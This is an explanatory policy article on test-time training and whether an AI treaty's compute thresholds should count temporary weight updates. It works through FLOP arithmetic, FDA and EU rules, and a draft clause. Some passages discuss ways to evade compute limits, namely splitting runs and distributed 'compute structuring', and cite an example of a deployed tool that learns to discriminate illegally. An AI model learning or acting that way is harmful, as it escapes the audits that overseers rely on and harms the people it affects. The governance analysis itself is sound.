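# Persistent and temporary weight updates as a line between AI training and inference

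## How a model's weights can change while it answers

Test-time training is a family of methods in which an AI model adjusts some of its own weights while it works on an input. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. Developers ordinarily set them in training and then run the model unchanged for all its users, a stage called inference. A draft treaty on advanced AI would cap training while letting existing models keep running, but a model that trains itself as it answers is doing both at once. One possible fix is a persistence rule, under which a treaty would regulate only the weight changes that a system keeps, not those it discards. Hardly anyone has argued for or against such a rule directly, so the relevant material comes from technical papers about how the updates work and treaty text about training in general.

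### One query, three systems

Suppose a lawyer gives a language model a 300-page contract and asks which clauses conflict. A frozen model loads its base weights (the declared weights it holds before serving any request), reads the contract and writes an answer. It keeps what it works out about the contract in temporary working memory, which the operator clears when the conversation ends. The weights stay the same throughout, so the next user gets an identical model.

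Suppose the model trains on the contract as it reads. It starts from the same base weights, adjusts some of them to better predict the contract's text, answers the lawyer with the adjusted weights, and then restores the originals. The weights carry information about the contract for a few minutes, but the student still gets the base model. This is a temporary, or ephemeral, update.

A system that makes persistent updates works the same way as one that makes temporary updates until it has answered, but then it keeps the changed weights instead of restoring the originals. The student's question therefore goes to weights that the lawyer's contract has already changed. The question changes them a little further, and the next user gets a model with both changes. When designers want a model to gain new abilities this way over time without losing old ones, they call it continual learning. The lawyer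 could not tell from the answer whether the system kept its update, because the two kinds of system differ only in what they do afterwards.

In almost all commercial practice, a model's weights still stay fixed while it answers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "train then deploy" paradigm and describes it as a limitation, because a model with fixed weights can adapt to long, evolving tasks only through whatever text fits into its context window.

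### Weights, gradients and working memory

Training works by small corrections. A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on some piece of data, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η × g

Here g is the gradient for that weight, and η, the learning rate, scales the step. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the step changes the weight to 0.498. Ordinary training repeats this step over enormous amounts of data. A frozen model computes no gradients at inference.

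Many training methods also store extra numbers alongside each weight, typically a running average of its recent gradients, so that earlier steps influence the next one. These numbers, called the optimiser state, affect how the weights change but do not directly affect the model's answers.

Training can leave the original weights unchanged. An adapter is a small set of added weights that modifies a frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA pair of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 262,000. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used an adapter of that rank to train an open model from OpenAI on one scientific problem at a time. They wanted a single good solution, so their algorithm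 returns the best one it found, not the trained weights. They point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal is the trained model.

Models with frozen weights also have temporary state. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes a "key" and a "value" for each token (a word or part of a word) and stores them in a key-value cache for use in processing later tokens. As the text gets longer, the cache grows, and so does the computation needed for each new token. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this growth by compressing the text into weights instead.

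Weights and working memory can therefore do much the same job, and their mathematics sometimes coincides. Tandon and colleagues note that one established form of test-time training becomes linear attention, a variant of the standard transformer mechanism that needs less computation, if each step takes its gradient at the starting weights instead of the latest ones. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats the running state of its attention method as "the adapted parameter" of a test-time training procedure. Whether a block of numbers counts as weights or as memory depends partly on how the method is described, which is a problem for any legal text that uses the word "parameters".

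### The update-and-reset cycle

The versions of test-time training share a common cycle, which starts when the system loads the base weights, W₀. Designers usually let the method change only a subset, the fast weights, and keep the rest fixed. Feng and colleagues update one matrix in each MLP block, the layers that process each token separately after attention has mixed information between tokens. Tandon and colleagues update MLP layers only in the last quarter of the network, and place a second, fixed MLP layer beside each one to protect what the model learned earlier.

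Next the system needs a training signal. Nobody supplies the correct answer to the lawyer's question, so the signal has to come from the input. With text, the model can learn to predict each token of the contract from the tokens before it. With images, a program can rotate a picture and have the model predict the angle. Some problems come with an automatic score, such as the speed of a piece of code, so the model can make many attempts and train on the results. Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated 512 attempts for every training step.

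Then come the steps themselves. In the simplest version that Tandon and colleagues describe, the model reads token by token and updates after each one:

W₁ = W₀ − η∇ℓ₁(W₀), W₂ = W₁ − η∇ℓ₂(W₁), and so on,

where ℓ₁ is the loss on predicting the first token, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and ∇ denotes the gradient. Updating on single tokens is slow, and one odd token can throw the weights off, so in their main experiments the researchers took one step per thousand tokens. A text of 128,000 tokens then needs 128 steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 steps per problem.

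The model answers with the weights it has reached, but it can keep learning as it answers. In the method of Tandon and colleagues, the model takes another gradient step after every thousand tokens it writes, training on those tokens before it continues.

The cycle ends with a reset, which depends on where the changes were stored. If they are in an adapter, the system deletes it, and the base matrices are unchanged. If the method overwrote weights in place, as that of Feng and colleagues does, the system has to reload the originals or restore them from a saved copy. It must also clear any optimiser state, or momentum from the lawyer's contract would affect the first update on the student's question.

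Tandon and colleagues prepare the model for this cycle during training. They treat each training text like a user's input, run the temporary updates on it, measure the loss along the way, and adjust W₀ so that these updates will work better. They call the temporary updates the inner loop and the adjustment of W₀ the outer loop. In a small demonstration model, temporary updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it they brought the model close to one with full attention. Part of a temporary update's benefit therefore comes from earlier, entirely persistent training, which a cap on training would already cover.

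### What changes when the reset is left out

Tandon and colleagues trace one form of test-time training, in which a model retrains on stored examples that resemble the test input, to statistical work of the 1970s. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) later introduced the term and gave the clearest early statement of the choice between resetting the updated weights and keeping them. It was published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020.

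Under distribution shift, an image classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on noisy or blurred ones, and its developers cannot anticipate every kind of damage. To address this, Sun and colleagues built a Y-shaped network. The stem extracts features from the image, one branch names the object, and the other predicts how far the image has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). They trained both branches together on clean images. When a test image arrives, the method makes several altered copies, rotates them, and adjusts the stem so that the rotation branch predicts the rotations better. The object branch then classifies the image using the adjusted stem.

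In the standard version, the method starts from the original trained weights for every image, takes ten gradient steps, predicts, and discards the updated weights. In the online version, it starts from the weights as updated on the previous image and takes a single step. Both versions use a learning rate of 0.001 and zero momentum, so there is no running average of gradients to reset.

In the standard version, the weights are a function of W₀ and the current image, so anyone who has both can in principle recompute them. The online version leaves out the reset, so its weights depend on every image so far and on their order. Sun and colleagues shuffled their test sets so that the order would not distort the results. The amount of computation can be a misleading measure of lasting change. On a test set of 50,000 images, the standard version takes 500,000 gradient steps and ends with its original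 weights, while the online version takes 50,000 steps and ends with weights that all 50,000 images have altered. A regulator who counted only operations would therefore rank the standard version as the larger piece of training.

Keeping the updates improved accuracy in these experiments. On ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, the standard version always beat a frozen model, and the online version more than tripled the frozen model's accuracy on many types of damage. The online version's accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 images and was still rising at the end of the 50,000, although the method used no correct labels. On ordinary video frames the two versions differed only slightly, with the standard version reaching 63.8 per cent accuracy and the online version 64.3 per cent.

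Sun and colleagues recommend the online version, which keeps each update, when successive inputs come from the same source or from one that changes smoothly, as when every photograph passes through the same faulty lens. A public chatbot receives unrelated requests, such as a contract followed by a chemistry question, so it might gain nothing from keeping every update, or get worse. The researchers also found that an update helps when the gradient of the practice task (rotation) points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the real task. They proved this for a simplified class of models, and across 75 test sets the correlation between gradient match and improvement was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one.

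Some later methods reset the weights less often than after every input, and others never reset them. Tandon and colleagues explain that earlier methods reset after each prediction because researchers treated test cases as independent of one another, whereas a robot or video system experiences a connected sequence. They cite a robot manipulation experiment in which dropping the reset led to a much larger improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that adapt over a whole batch of similar data and return to their source weights only when the type of data changes, and others that adapt through a series of changing conditions without resetting.

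In some designs an update has no clear end. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which two copies of a model start with the same weights. The student copy takes gradient steps on incoming data. The teacher copy usually makes the predictions, and after each step its weights become a blend of, for example, 99.9 per cent of their previous values and 0.1 per cent of the student's. After a thousand steps the original weights still make up about 37 per cent of the teacher. Each input's influence fades over hundreds of steps, and the system never discards it at a single point.

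The term "test-time training" covers both temporary and persistent weight updates. Tandon and colleagues define it as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test case, which leaves open what happens to the weights afterward. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, place such updates among changes that last for a session. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, list test-time training under parameter changes that persist across sessions. Each classification fits some real systems, so a treaty that exempted "test-time training" by name would also exempt some persistent learning.

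### Why a treaty would need the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the draft that raises the problem most directly. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the computation used in training. The aim is to prevent new and more dangerous systems from being built "while still allowing continued use of current AI technology". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the proposal begins with training because large training runs currently produce the most capable AI.

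Separating training from inference also makes inspection manageable. Under the draft agreement, monitoring of AI chips starts by determining whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference already existed, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means, so their plan depends on acting before then. They also warn that a future method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) would endanger both the agreement and its verification.

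With frozen models the line is easy to state, since training changes weights and inference does not. Test-time training removes this distinction by updating weights during inference. Its originators, Sun and colleagues, intended this and hoped that researchers would give up "the artificial division between training and testing altogether". The MIRI draft defines a training run by the optimisation of parameters, without mentioning how long the result lasts. On that wording, updating the weights on the lawyer's contract would count as a very small training run, even if the system restored every weight a minute later.

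There are three main views of how a treaty should treat weight changes made while a model answers. One is that every optimisation of weights is training, whether or not the new weights are kept. Another is that a treaty should regulate only persistent changes and leave temporary ones to the rules for inference. The third is that a treaty should base its limits on something other than weight changes, such as the computation a system uses or what it can do. The choice depends on whether temporary updates add capability that matters, when an update stops being temporary, what can survive its deletion, and whether an inspector could confirm the deletion.

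## The view that every optimisation of weights is training

The simplest way for a treaty to handle a model that trains as it answers is to count the updating as training, whether or not the new weights are kept. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already has this effect, because it defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Parameters, such as weights, specify how information moves through a neural network. The definition's listed examples include pre-training (the first, large-scale stage), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale hyperparameter searches.

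The definition sets no minimum duration, so it covers temporary updates. Its examples of training include large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many copies of a model with different settings, such as learning rates, and usually keep only the best one. This also suggests that discarding the weights makes no difference to whether a process counts as training.

Scher and colleagues exempt methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, and give prompting as the example. A user who pastes a contract into a prompt changes only the model's working memory. The exemption is part of a separate definition, of "methods used to create frontier models", so it does not strictly limit what counts as a training run. It probably would not cover an operator who stored the lawyer's update in an adapter, even though the original weights stayed frozen, because the adapter's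 numbers are also parameters that the system has optimised.

Later versions keep the same definition. MIRI amended the draft in April 2026, but the change concerned clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues' July 2026 version in conference proceedings contains only the main paper and refers readers to the full report for the treaty articles. A sister draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same wording on training runs and prompting in its *Article II*.

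### The three thresholds

Most training runs would be legal under the draft. Its limits depend on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run:

- Above 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a run needs advance reporting and approval.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which means any training after a model's pre-training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans all training.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval or monitoring. Sixteen H100s (Nvidia AI chips) would take about a week to reach that figure and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025.

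Post-training has a separate limit because some models are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had released the weights. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to prevent heavy modification, so they classify any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. An update made while a model answers also comes after pre-training, even if the model is new, so test-time training falls under the post-training ban, which starts at 10²³ FLOP.

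### Why duration might not matter

Under this definition, an inspector who finds a system computing gradients and changing weights can immediately classify the activity as training. A persistence rule would also require the inspector to wait and check whether the system restored the old weights after answering.

Operators can also change their minds. A company might train a model for a week, describe it as temporary, and then have a strong reason to keep it because it performs far better than expected. If the treaty counted the week's computation from the start, the company would gain nothing by calling the model temporary.

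A third reason comes from the purpose of the thresholds. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal, but that nobody can know what an AI can do until someone has trained it, "and by then it might be too late". Developers can, however, estimate the computation in advance. On this reasoning, a treaty that exempted temporary updates, however large, would be dangerous, because a very large update could produce a model that does its damage before the operator deletes it the next day.

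Scher and colleagues have a similar reason for defining AI broadly. They worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that fall just outside the definition. A definition of training that depended on saving the weights would similarly encourage researchers to design systems that learn a great deal but technically save nothing.

These arguments are strongest for large updates. Most updates a deployed model would make are tiny, and the definition matters for those only if the treaty adds them together.

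### One query and a hundred million

Take a model with 70 billion weights and a user who submits a document of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. As a rule of thumb, training costs 6 FLOP per weight per token. Processing the token takes about 2 (one multiplication and one addition for each weight), and computing the gradients takes about 4 more. If the system goes over the document four times, the update costs:

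70 × 10⁹ weights × 6 FLOP × 10,000 tokens × 4 passes ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is about 600,000 times below the Monitored Threshold. A single H100 at the speed given in the draft would finish in 17 seconds. Methods that use more compute also stay below the threshold. The scientific-discovery method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues trains on 512 attempts at each of 50 steps. If every attempt were 10,000 tokens long on the same 70-billion-weight model, one training pass over all of them would take about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the threshold.

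Now suppose the service receives 100 million such queries a day and makes a temporary update for each. The updates cost 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day in total. If the treaty added them up, the service would cross all three thresholds on its first day:

| Threshold | Consequence | Queries needed | Time at 100 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting and approval | 600,000 | 9 minutes |
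| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 million | 86 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 60 million | 14 hours |

The total depends on the method, but not enough to change the result. If the system updated only the last quarter of the network's layers, it would need gradients only for those layers, and computation would fall to about 3 FLOP per weight per token. With one pass over the document instead of four, the daily total would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the service would still cross the post-training limit in half a day. Lower numerical precision would not reduce the counted total, because the draft counts the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

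A frozen model serving the same users would use about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day just to read the documents. None of that would count towards the thresholds, because no weights change.

### Does the treaty add the runs up?

Articles II and IV do not specify whether the hundred million updates are one training run or a hundred million separate runs. Article IV bans "any training run" above a threshold, so the threshold applies to each run individually. Each update in the example starts from the same base weights, finishes before the answer does, and has no effect on any other update, so it is natural to treat each one as a separate run.

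Other parts of the draft favour counting a model's total operations across runs. In their notes on the definitions, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as covering "the total operations used to train an AI". According to MIRI's post on the thresholds, people may post-train older models up to the post-training limit, which sounds like a cap on the total for each model. Without such a cap, a developer could modify an old model as heavily as it liked in a series of runs that each stayed just under 10²³ FLOP, and the separate post-training limit would achieve little. The hyperparameter example also treats many separate optimisations as a single run, although they all serve to produce one model.

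Measures of training computation outside the draft also tend to use totals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the subject describes safety proposals that use total training compute as a proxy for a general-purpose model's capability. A commenter on MIRI's post on thresholds noted that California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

If inspectors count each query separately, the service is legal and needs no approval, however many users it has. The treaty classifies temporary updates as training, but the practical result is the same as if it had exempted them. Separate counting also leaves a gap if the system stops resetting its weights between queries, as in the online version of Sun and colleagues' method. A hundred million consecutive updates could change a model a great deal, though none of them would come near a threshold.

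If inspectors instead add everything up, the service would need approval after 86 minutes. Before a monitored run starts, the operator must submit all the training code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must give written approval. In test-time training the data are the users' questions, so the operator could not submit them in advance, and the service would become illegal once it passed the limit. Under Article II, the coalition would also have to assume that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, even when the service is a chatbot adapting to its users' documents.

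A smaller service would still cross the post-training limit, but more slowly. At 100,000 queries a day, it would take about two months. The problem would be worse for models with public weights if the budget applied to each model rather than each operator, because small updates by thousands of unconnected people would count toward the same total under the treaty.

The total also loses its connection with capability. Training computation is a useful proxy for capability because all of it goes into one set of weights. In the example, the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is spread over a hundred million copies that no longer exist, none of which received more than 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of extra training.

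A better rule would add two updates together only if one started from weights that the other had changed. The standard version of Sun and colleagues' method, which resets after every image, would then count as thousands of small runs, and the online version as one long run. This rule would close the gap left by separate counting without banning ordinary use. But to apply it, inspectors would have to know whether the system returned to its base weights after each query, and the main attraction of treating every optimisation as training was that they would not need to know this.

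### Does the ban on evasive methods help?

Article VIII of the draft restricts some AI research, including "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". This restriction is of limited use here, although it might seem to cover anyone who divides a large run into many small ones.

The clause restricts research into methods, so it may not cover an operator who uses an established method in small pieces. Whether it applies also depends on purpose. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Tandon and colleagues developed their methods to avoid a compute limit. A company that designed a system specifically to turn one long training run into millions of small ones would meet the description, but inspectors would have to prove that this was the system's purpose.

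A more relevant clause in the same article restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required. In their notes, Scher and colleagues extend the research ban to advances in the algorithms used for inference as well as for pre-training and post-training. A major improvement in test-time training could therefore fall under the ban even if the updates were temporary. The coalition's research division would decide whether to prohibit the work or only monitor it.

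That would mainly limit new methods. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, which MIRI expects to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement. Test-time training is already published, so an operator could probably use today's versions. If each query counts as a separate run, the list would not apply at all.

### Overbreadth and carveouts

The main objection to this view is that it is far too broad. It counts as training any weight update that lets a camera system adjust to a dirty lens or a medical device adapt to a patient. The word "parameters" makes the problem worse. Some forms of test-time training are mathematically the same as a variant of attention, so a strict reading might cover models that most engineers would call frozen.

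Scher and colleagues have a partial answer. The coalition's technical body may authorise exceptions, or carveouts, for particular kinds of training. MIRI gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. Under Article IV of the sister draft, *If Anyone Builds It*, a carveout needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. It can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For ordinary applications in that range, 30 days without a response from the supervising agency counts as approval, although the agency can extend the period. MIRI's approval process is stricter because both the American and the Chinese inspectors must agree in writing.

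Carveouts work reasonably well for the camera and the medical device, which have narrow purposes that a technical body can describe and check. They work badly for a general-purpose chatbot, which is the kind of system the treaty is meant to control and whose updates could concern anything a user asks about. The United States and China would also each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so a company could not plan a product around a carveout it had not yet received.

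The technical body could instead clarify the definition. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, it may update most definitions without a formal amendment, subject to veto. It could decide that updates that are reset after each request do not count towards a total, but that would be a persistence rule, and it would need a test for what counts as a reset. Only the strict view's default would remain. Updates would count as training unless the operator showed, before starting the service, that they were temporary.

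### The amendment on small clusters

MIRI has already dealt with one case where small amounts add up, in the rules on hardware. The original draft required governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer could try to avoid this by spreading a training run over thousands of smaller groups of chips that exchange results over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists "compute structuring" as a risk of such methods. This means arranging hardware or workloads so that each piece stays below a regulatory limit.

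The original wording already covered this case, since it counted chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this wording was hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The April 2026 amendment therefore added a second limit, on memory. A cluster must now be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the first limit. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and quintuples the number of sites it needs.

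The amendment made evasion more expensive but did not rule it out. Rahman (2026) studied the problem in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, using simulations based on published experiments. According to MIRI's summary, less than $4 billion of hardware in small, unmonitored groups could pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The summary calls such costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" and also recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

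Per-query training differs from this in two ways. First, nobody would need to hide it. At the speed given in the draft, updates alone would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for the 100-million-query service, so it would have to run in declared facilities, where the operator could report the total openly. Second, distributed sites pool their gradients to build one model, while temporary updates to the same base model stay separate unless the operator saves and merges them.

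The memory limit still suggests a way to regulate per-query training. It gave inspectors something to measure at each site, so they no longer had to prove that the sites were working together. For test-time training, the equivalent might be a limit on the training compute that a single request can trigger. A limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP would be about 600 times what the 10,000-token query needs, but the version of the scientific-discovery method estimated above to need 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP would exceed it. The limit would also stop a company from training a large model in one long "session". It would not stop a service from carrying small updates over from one request to the next, so the treaty would still need a rule about which changes the system keeps.

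## The view that only persistent changes should be regulated

Under a persistence rule, by contrast, weight updates would count as training only if the system kept them past a stated point, and those updates would face the same thresholds as any other training.

### What a reset prevents

A service that answers 100 million queries a day and makes a temporary update for each would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on updates in a year, roughly 600 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans all training. But it would still load the same base weights at the end of the year, and would be no better at chemistry or programming than at the start. A developer who used the same computation to train one set of weights would probably have a far more capable model, and could go on improving it.

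Such a service does not build the new and more dangerous systems that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. This argument covers only accumulation. A single temporary update might still give a model a dangerous ability for the few minutes it lasts, and only experiments can show how likely that is.

The updated weights also resemble a frozen model's working memory. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) allows in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that test-time training may turn out to be "something like better memory or a longer context window". If so, a treaty that regulated it as training would treat a model that reads a contract by updating its weights differently from one that reads the same contract in its context window, and developers would choose between the two methods for legal reasons.

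Resetting a model after each session also keeps audits useful. Wilf-Townsend worries that an audit of a model before release will go out of date if the model then learns from its users, and that there will be at least as many models as users. He uses "continual learning" and "test-time training" interchangeably, so he does not separate lasting changes from temporary ones, but his main examples involve lasting changes. In one, an insurance agent's use of a specialised tool gradually teaches the tool to discriminate illegally. In another, a university laboratory slowly and inadvertently adds to a model's ability to help with a bioweapon. With resets, every session would start from the model that the auditors had examined. Auditors would still have to test the update procedure on many kinds of input, much as they now test a frozen model on many prompts.

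This view is attractive in practice because it would let companies offer test-time training lawfully. The updates of the 100-million-query service would not count, so inspectors would not have to add them up. Companies that retrain a deployed model on a schedule would not be exempt. Wilf-Townsend reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. Those updates reach every later user, so the computation behind them would count.

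### The closest existing proposal

No law or draft treaty seems to regulate only persistent changes, and no paper seems to argue for doing so, although a little-noticed proposal could exist. Wilf-Townsend asks a related question, whether regulators could permit some kinds of learning and forbid others, but he leaves it open.

The nearest match to this view is a scheme for documenting changes to AI models. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques for modifying a trained model, and one of its six dimensions is how long the change lasts. Permanent changes can be planned by the developer or made in response to an emergency. Cumulative changes build up through small updates, either up to a fixed limit or indefinitely. "Transient" changes last only while the model is working,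 and if they altered the weights, the system must explicitly restore the original weights afterwards.

Afdideh and colleagues suggest that a company making transient changes may need to show that its reset works, while one whose model learns indefinitely may need to monitor it for as long as it is in use. This is close to a persistence rule, since the oversight depends on what happens to the weights afterwards. But the scheme is meant for companies documenting their own products, especially in medicine. Its categories do not by themselves determine what the law requires, and it sets no limit on computation.

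Their scheme lists test-time adaptation as transient by default, but users are supposed to override that default according to what a particular deployment does. A treaty would also need to account for individual deployments. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* gives the example of Tent, a method that updates a model after each batch of inputs. One operator can run Tent with resets and another without, so inspectors could not determine from a list of approved methods which updates last.

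Some researchers doubt that there is a natural line between training and inference. Chen and colleagues rank improvements made during use by how long they last, from revised answers through test-time updates to changes to an agent's tools and instructions. They conclude that the old division "is dissolving into a continuum of update timescales". If they are right, any cut-off in a persistence rule would be arbitrary. The FLOP thresholds are arbitrary in the same way, since a run of 0.99 × 10²⁴ FLOP is hardly safer than one of 10²⁴.

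### How medical regulators treat software that learns

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already had to distinguish fixed software from software that learns, because it reviews medical devices before sale and a device that changes afterwards may no longer be the one it reviewed. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might read the same scan differently in June than in January. The paper divides adaptation into learning, which determines how the algorithm will change, and updating, which puts the new version into use.

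This definition of "locked" concerns behaviour over time and does not mention weights. A model that trains on each scan and then resets would seem to qualify, as long as its operator fixed any random choices. The same scan would start from the same base weights, cause the same update and get the same result in both months. By this interpretation, the standard version of Sun and colleagues' image classifier is locked and the online version is adaptive, and a persistence rule would draw the same line. But this stretches the definition, because the agency's examples of locked algorithms are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers.

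The paper was for discussion only. At the time, the FDA had typically cleared only locked algorithms, and a manufacturer that changed one would probably have needed a new review. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". The August 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

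The FDA illustrated the process in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), with a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the system to work faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer makes it 20 per cent faster with equivalent accuracy, records the change and needs no further permission. When the manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again because the plan does not cover that change. For automatic updates, the FDA suggested that manufacturers set limits, or "guardrails", on how far the software may change.

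The FDA checks the plan once, and the manufacturer checks each change against it. This arrangement can fail even under a single national regulator. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that manufacturers' submissions persistently lacked the technical detail needed to judge how reliable a model is and how it has changed.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also has special provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, that continue to learn after sale. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later work.

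Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This is similar to the FDA's change control plan, but for many kinds of high-risk system the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and many regulated products, including most medical devices of more than low risk.

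The Act does not specify whether a model that resets after every query "continues to learn". The concern about feedback loops suggests that legislators were thinking of effects that carry over to later use, but a strict reader could argue that a model computing gradients is learning. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Act also gives no technical definition of "substantial modification" that separates fine-tuning from other changes.

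### What a treaty between rivals could borrow

These rules rely on a regulator with power over the company. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell in the United States and has to accept its conditions, so the agency can leave much of the checking to the manufacturer's own records. The United States would have no reason to accept a Chinese laboratory's records as proof that it had reset its models, and China would have no reason to accept an American laboratory's, so a treaty would need evidence that each side could test for itself.

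The FDA's aim also differs from that of a treaty on dangerous AI. In the imaging example, the FDA sets a minimum level of accuracy to keep the device from getting worse. A treaty would set a maximum level of capability, and the problem would be a model that improved faster than expected. The FDA can also compare each change with the device's intended use. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparably narrow use, so inspectors could not list in advance everything it might learn to do.

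Advance approval of the procedure would transfer best. A service that trains on its users' questions cannot submit those questions to inspectors beforehand, but inspectors could approve its update procedure. The operator would declare which weights can change, how many steps the system takes and how it resets, and the inspectors would check that declaration once. If the operator changed the procedure, it would have to apply again, as the manufacturer in the FDA's example must do to use a different dose.

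### A sample clause

The persistence rule could enter the MIRI draft as an exception to its definition of a training run. The following wording is an illustration and comes from no existing draft:

> An optimisation of an AI's parameters is not a training run if (a) it starts from base weights that the operator has declared; (b) it serves one session with one person, lasting no more than 24 hours; (c) when the session ends, the operator reloads the declared base weights and deletes every changed weight, adapter, weight average and optimiser state that the session produced; and (d) all optimisation for the session, including any by other copies of the AI that it calls on, uses no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. If any condition fails, the optimisation is a training run from its first operation, and its operations count toward the operator's total for that model.

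Condition (a) stops an operator from starting a temporary update from the weights that an earlier one produced. The operator could still openly train the base weights and declare the new version, but that training would count.

The clause uses a session as its unit, but a treaty could choose a single request, a user or a number of hours. A request is the strictest unit and the easiest to define, but it would waste computation. If the lawyer asks 20 questions about a 300-page contract, the system would have to train on the contract 20 times. At about 200,000 tokens and four passes on the 70-billion-weight model, that raises the computation from 3.4 × 10¹⁷ to 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with no gain in safety. A session matches how chatbots already handle working memory, but it can stay open for months if nobody closes it, so the clause adds a 24-hour limit.

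If the unit were a user, the system could keep a private copy of the model for each customer and go on training it. One lawyer who submitted 100 documents of 10,000 tokens a day would take about 16 years to reach the Monitored Threshold, but a company whose 50,000 employees each submitted 20 such documents a day would push its copy past the threshold within a day. The clause therefore uses the words "a single person" and treats private copies that last beyond a session as persistent.

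It also counts those copies together. Ten thousand lawyers' copies would reach the threshold in about 14 hours, even though none had learned from another. Counting only updates that build on one another would be fairer, but developers can merge separately trained models into one. If inspectors could confirm that the copies stayed separate, the treaty could keep a separate total for each.

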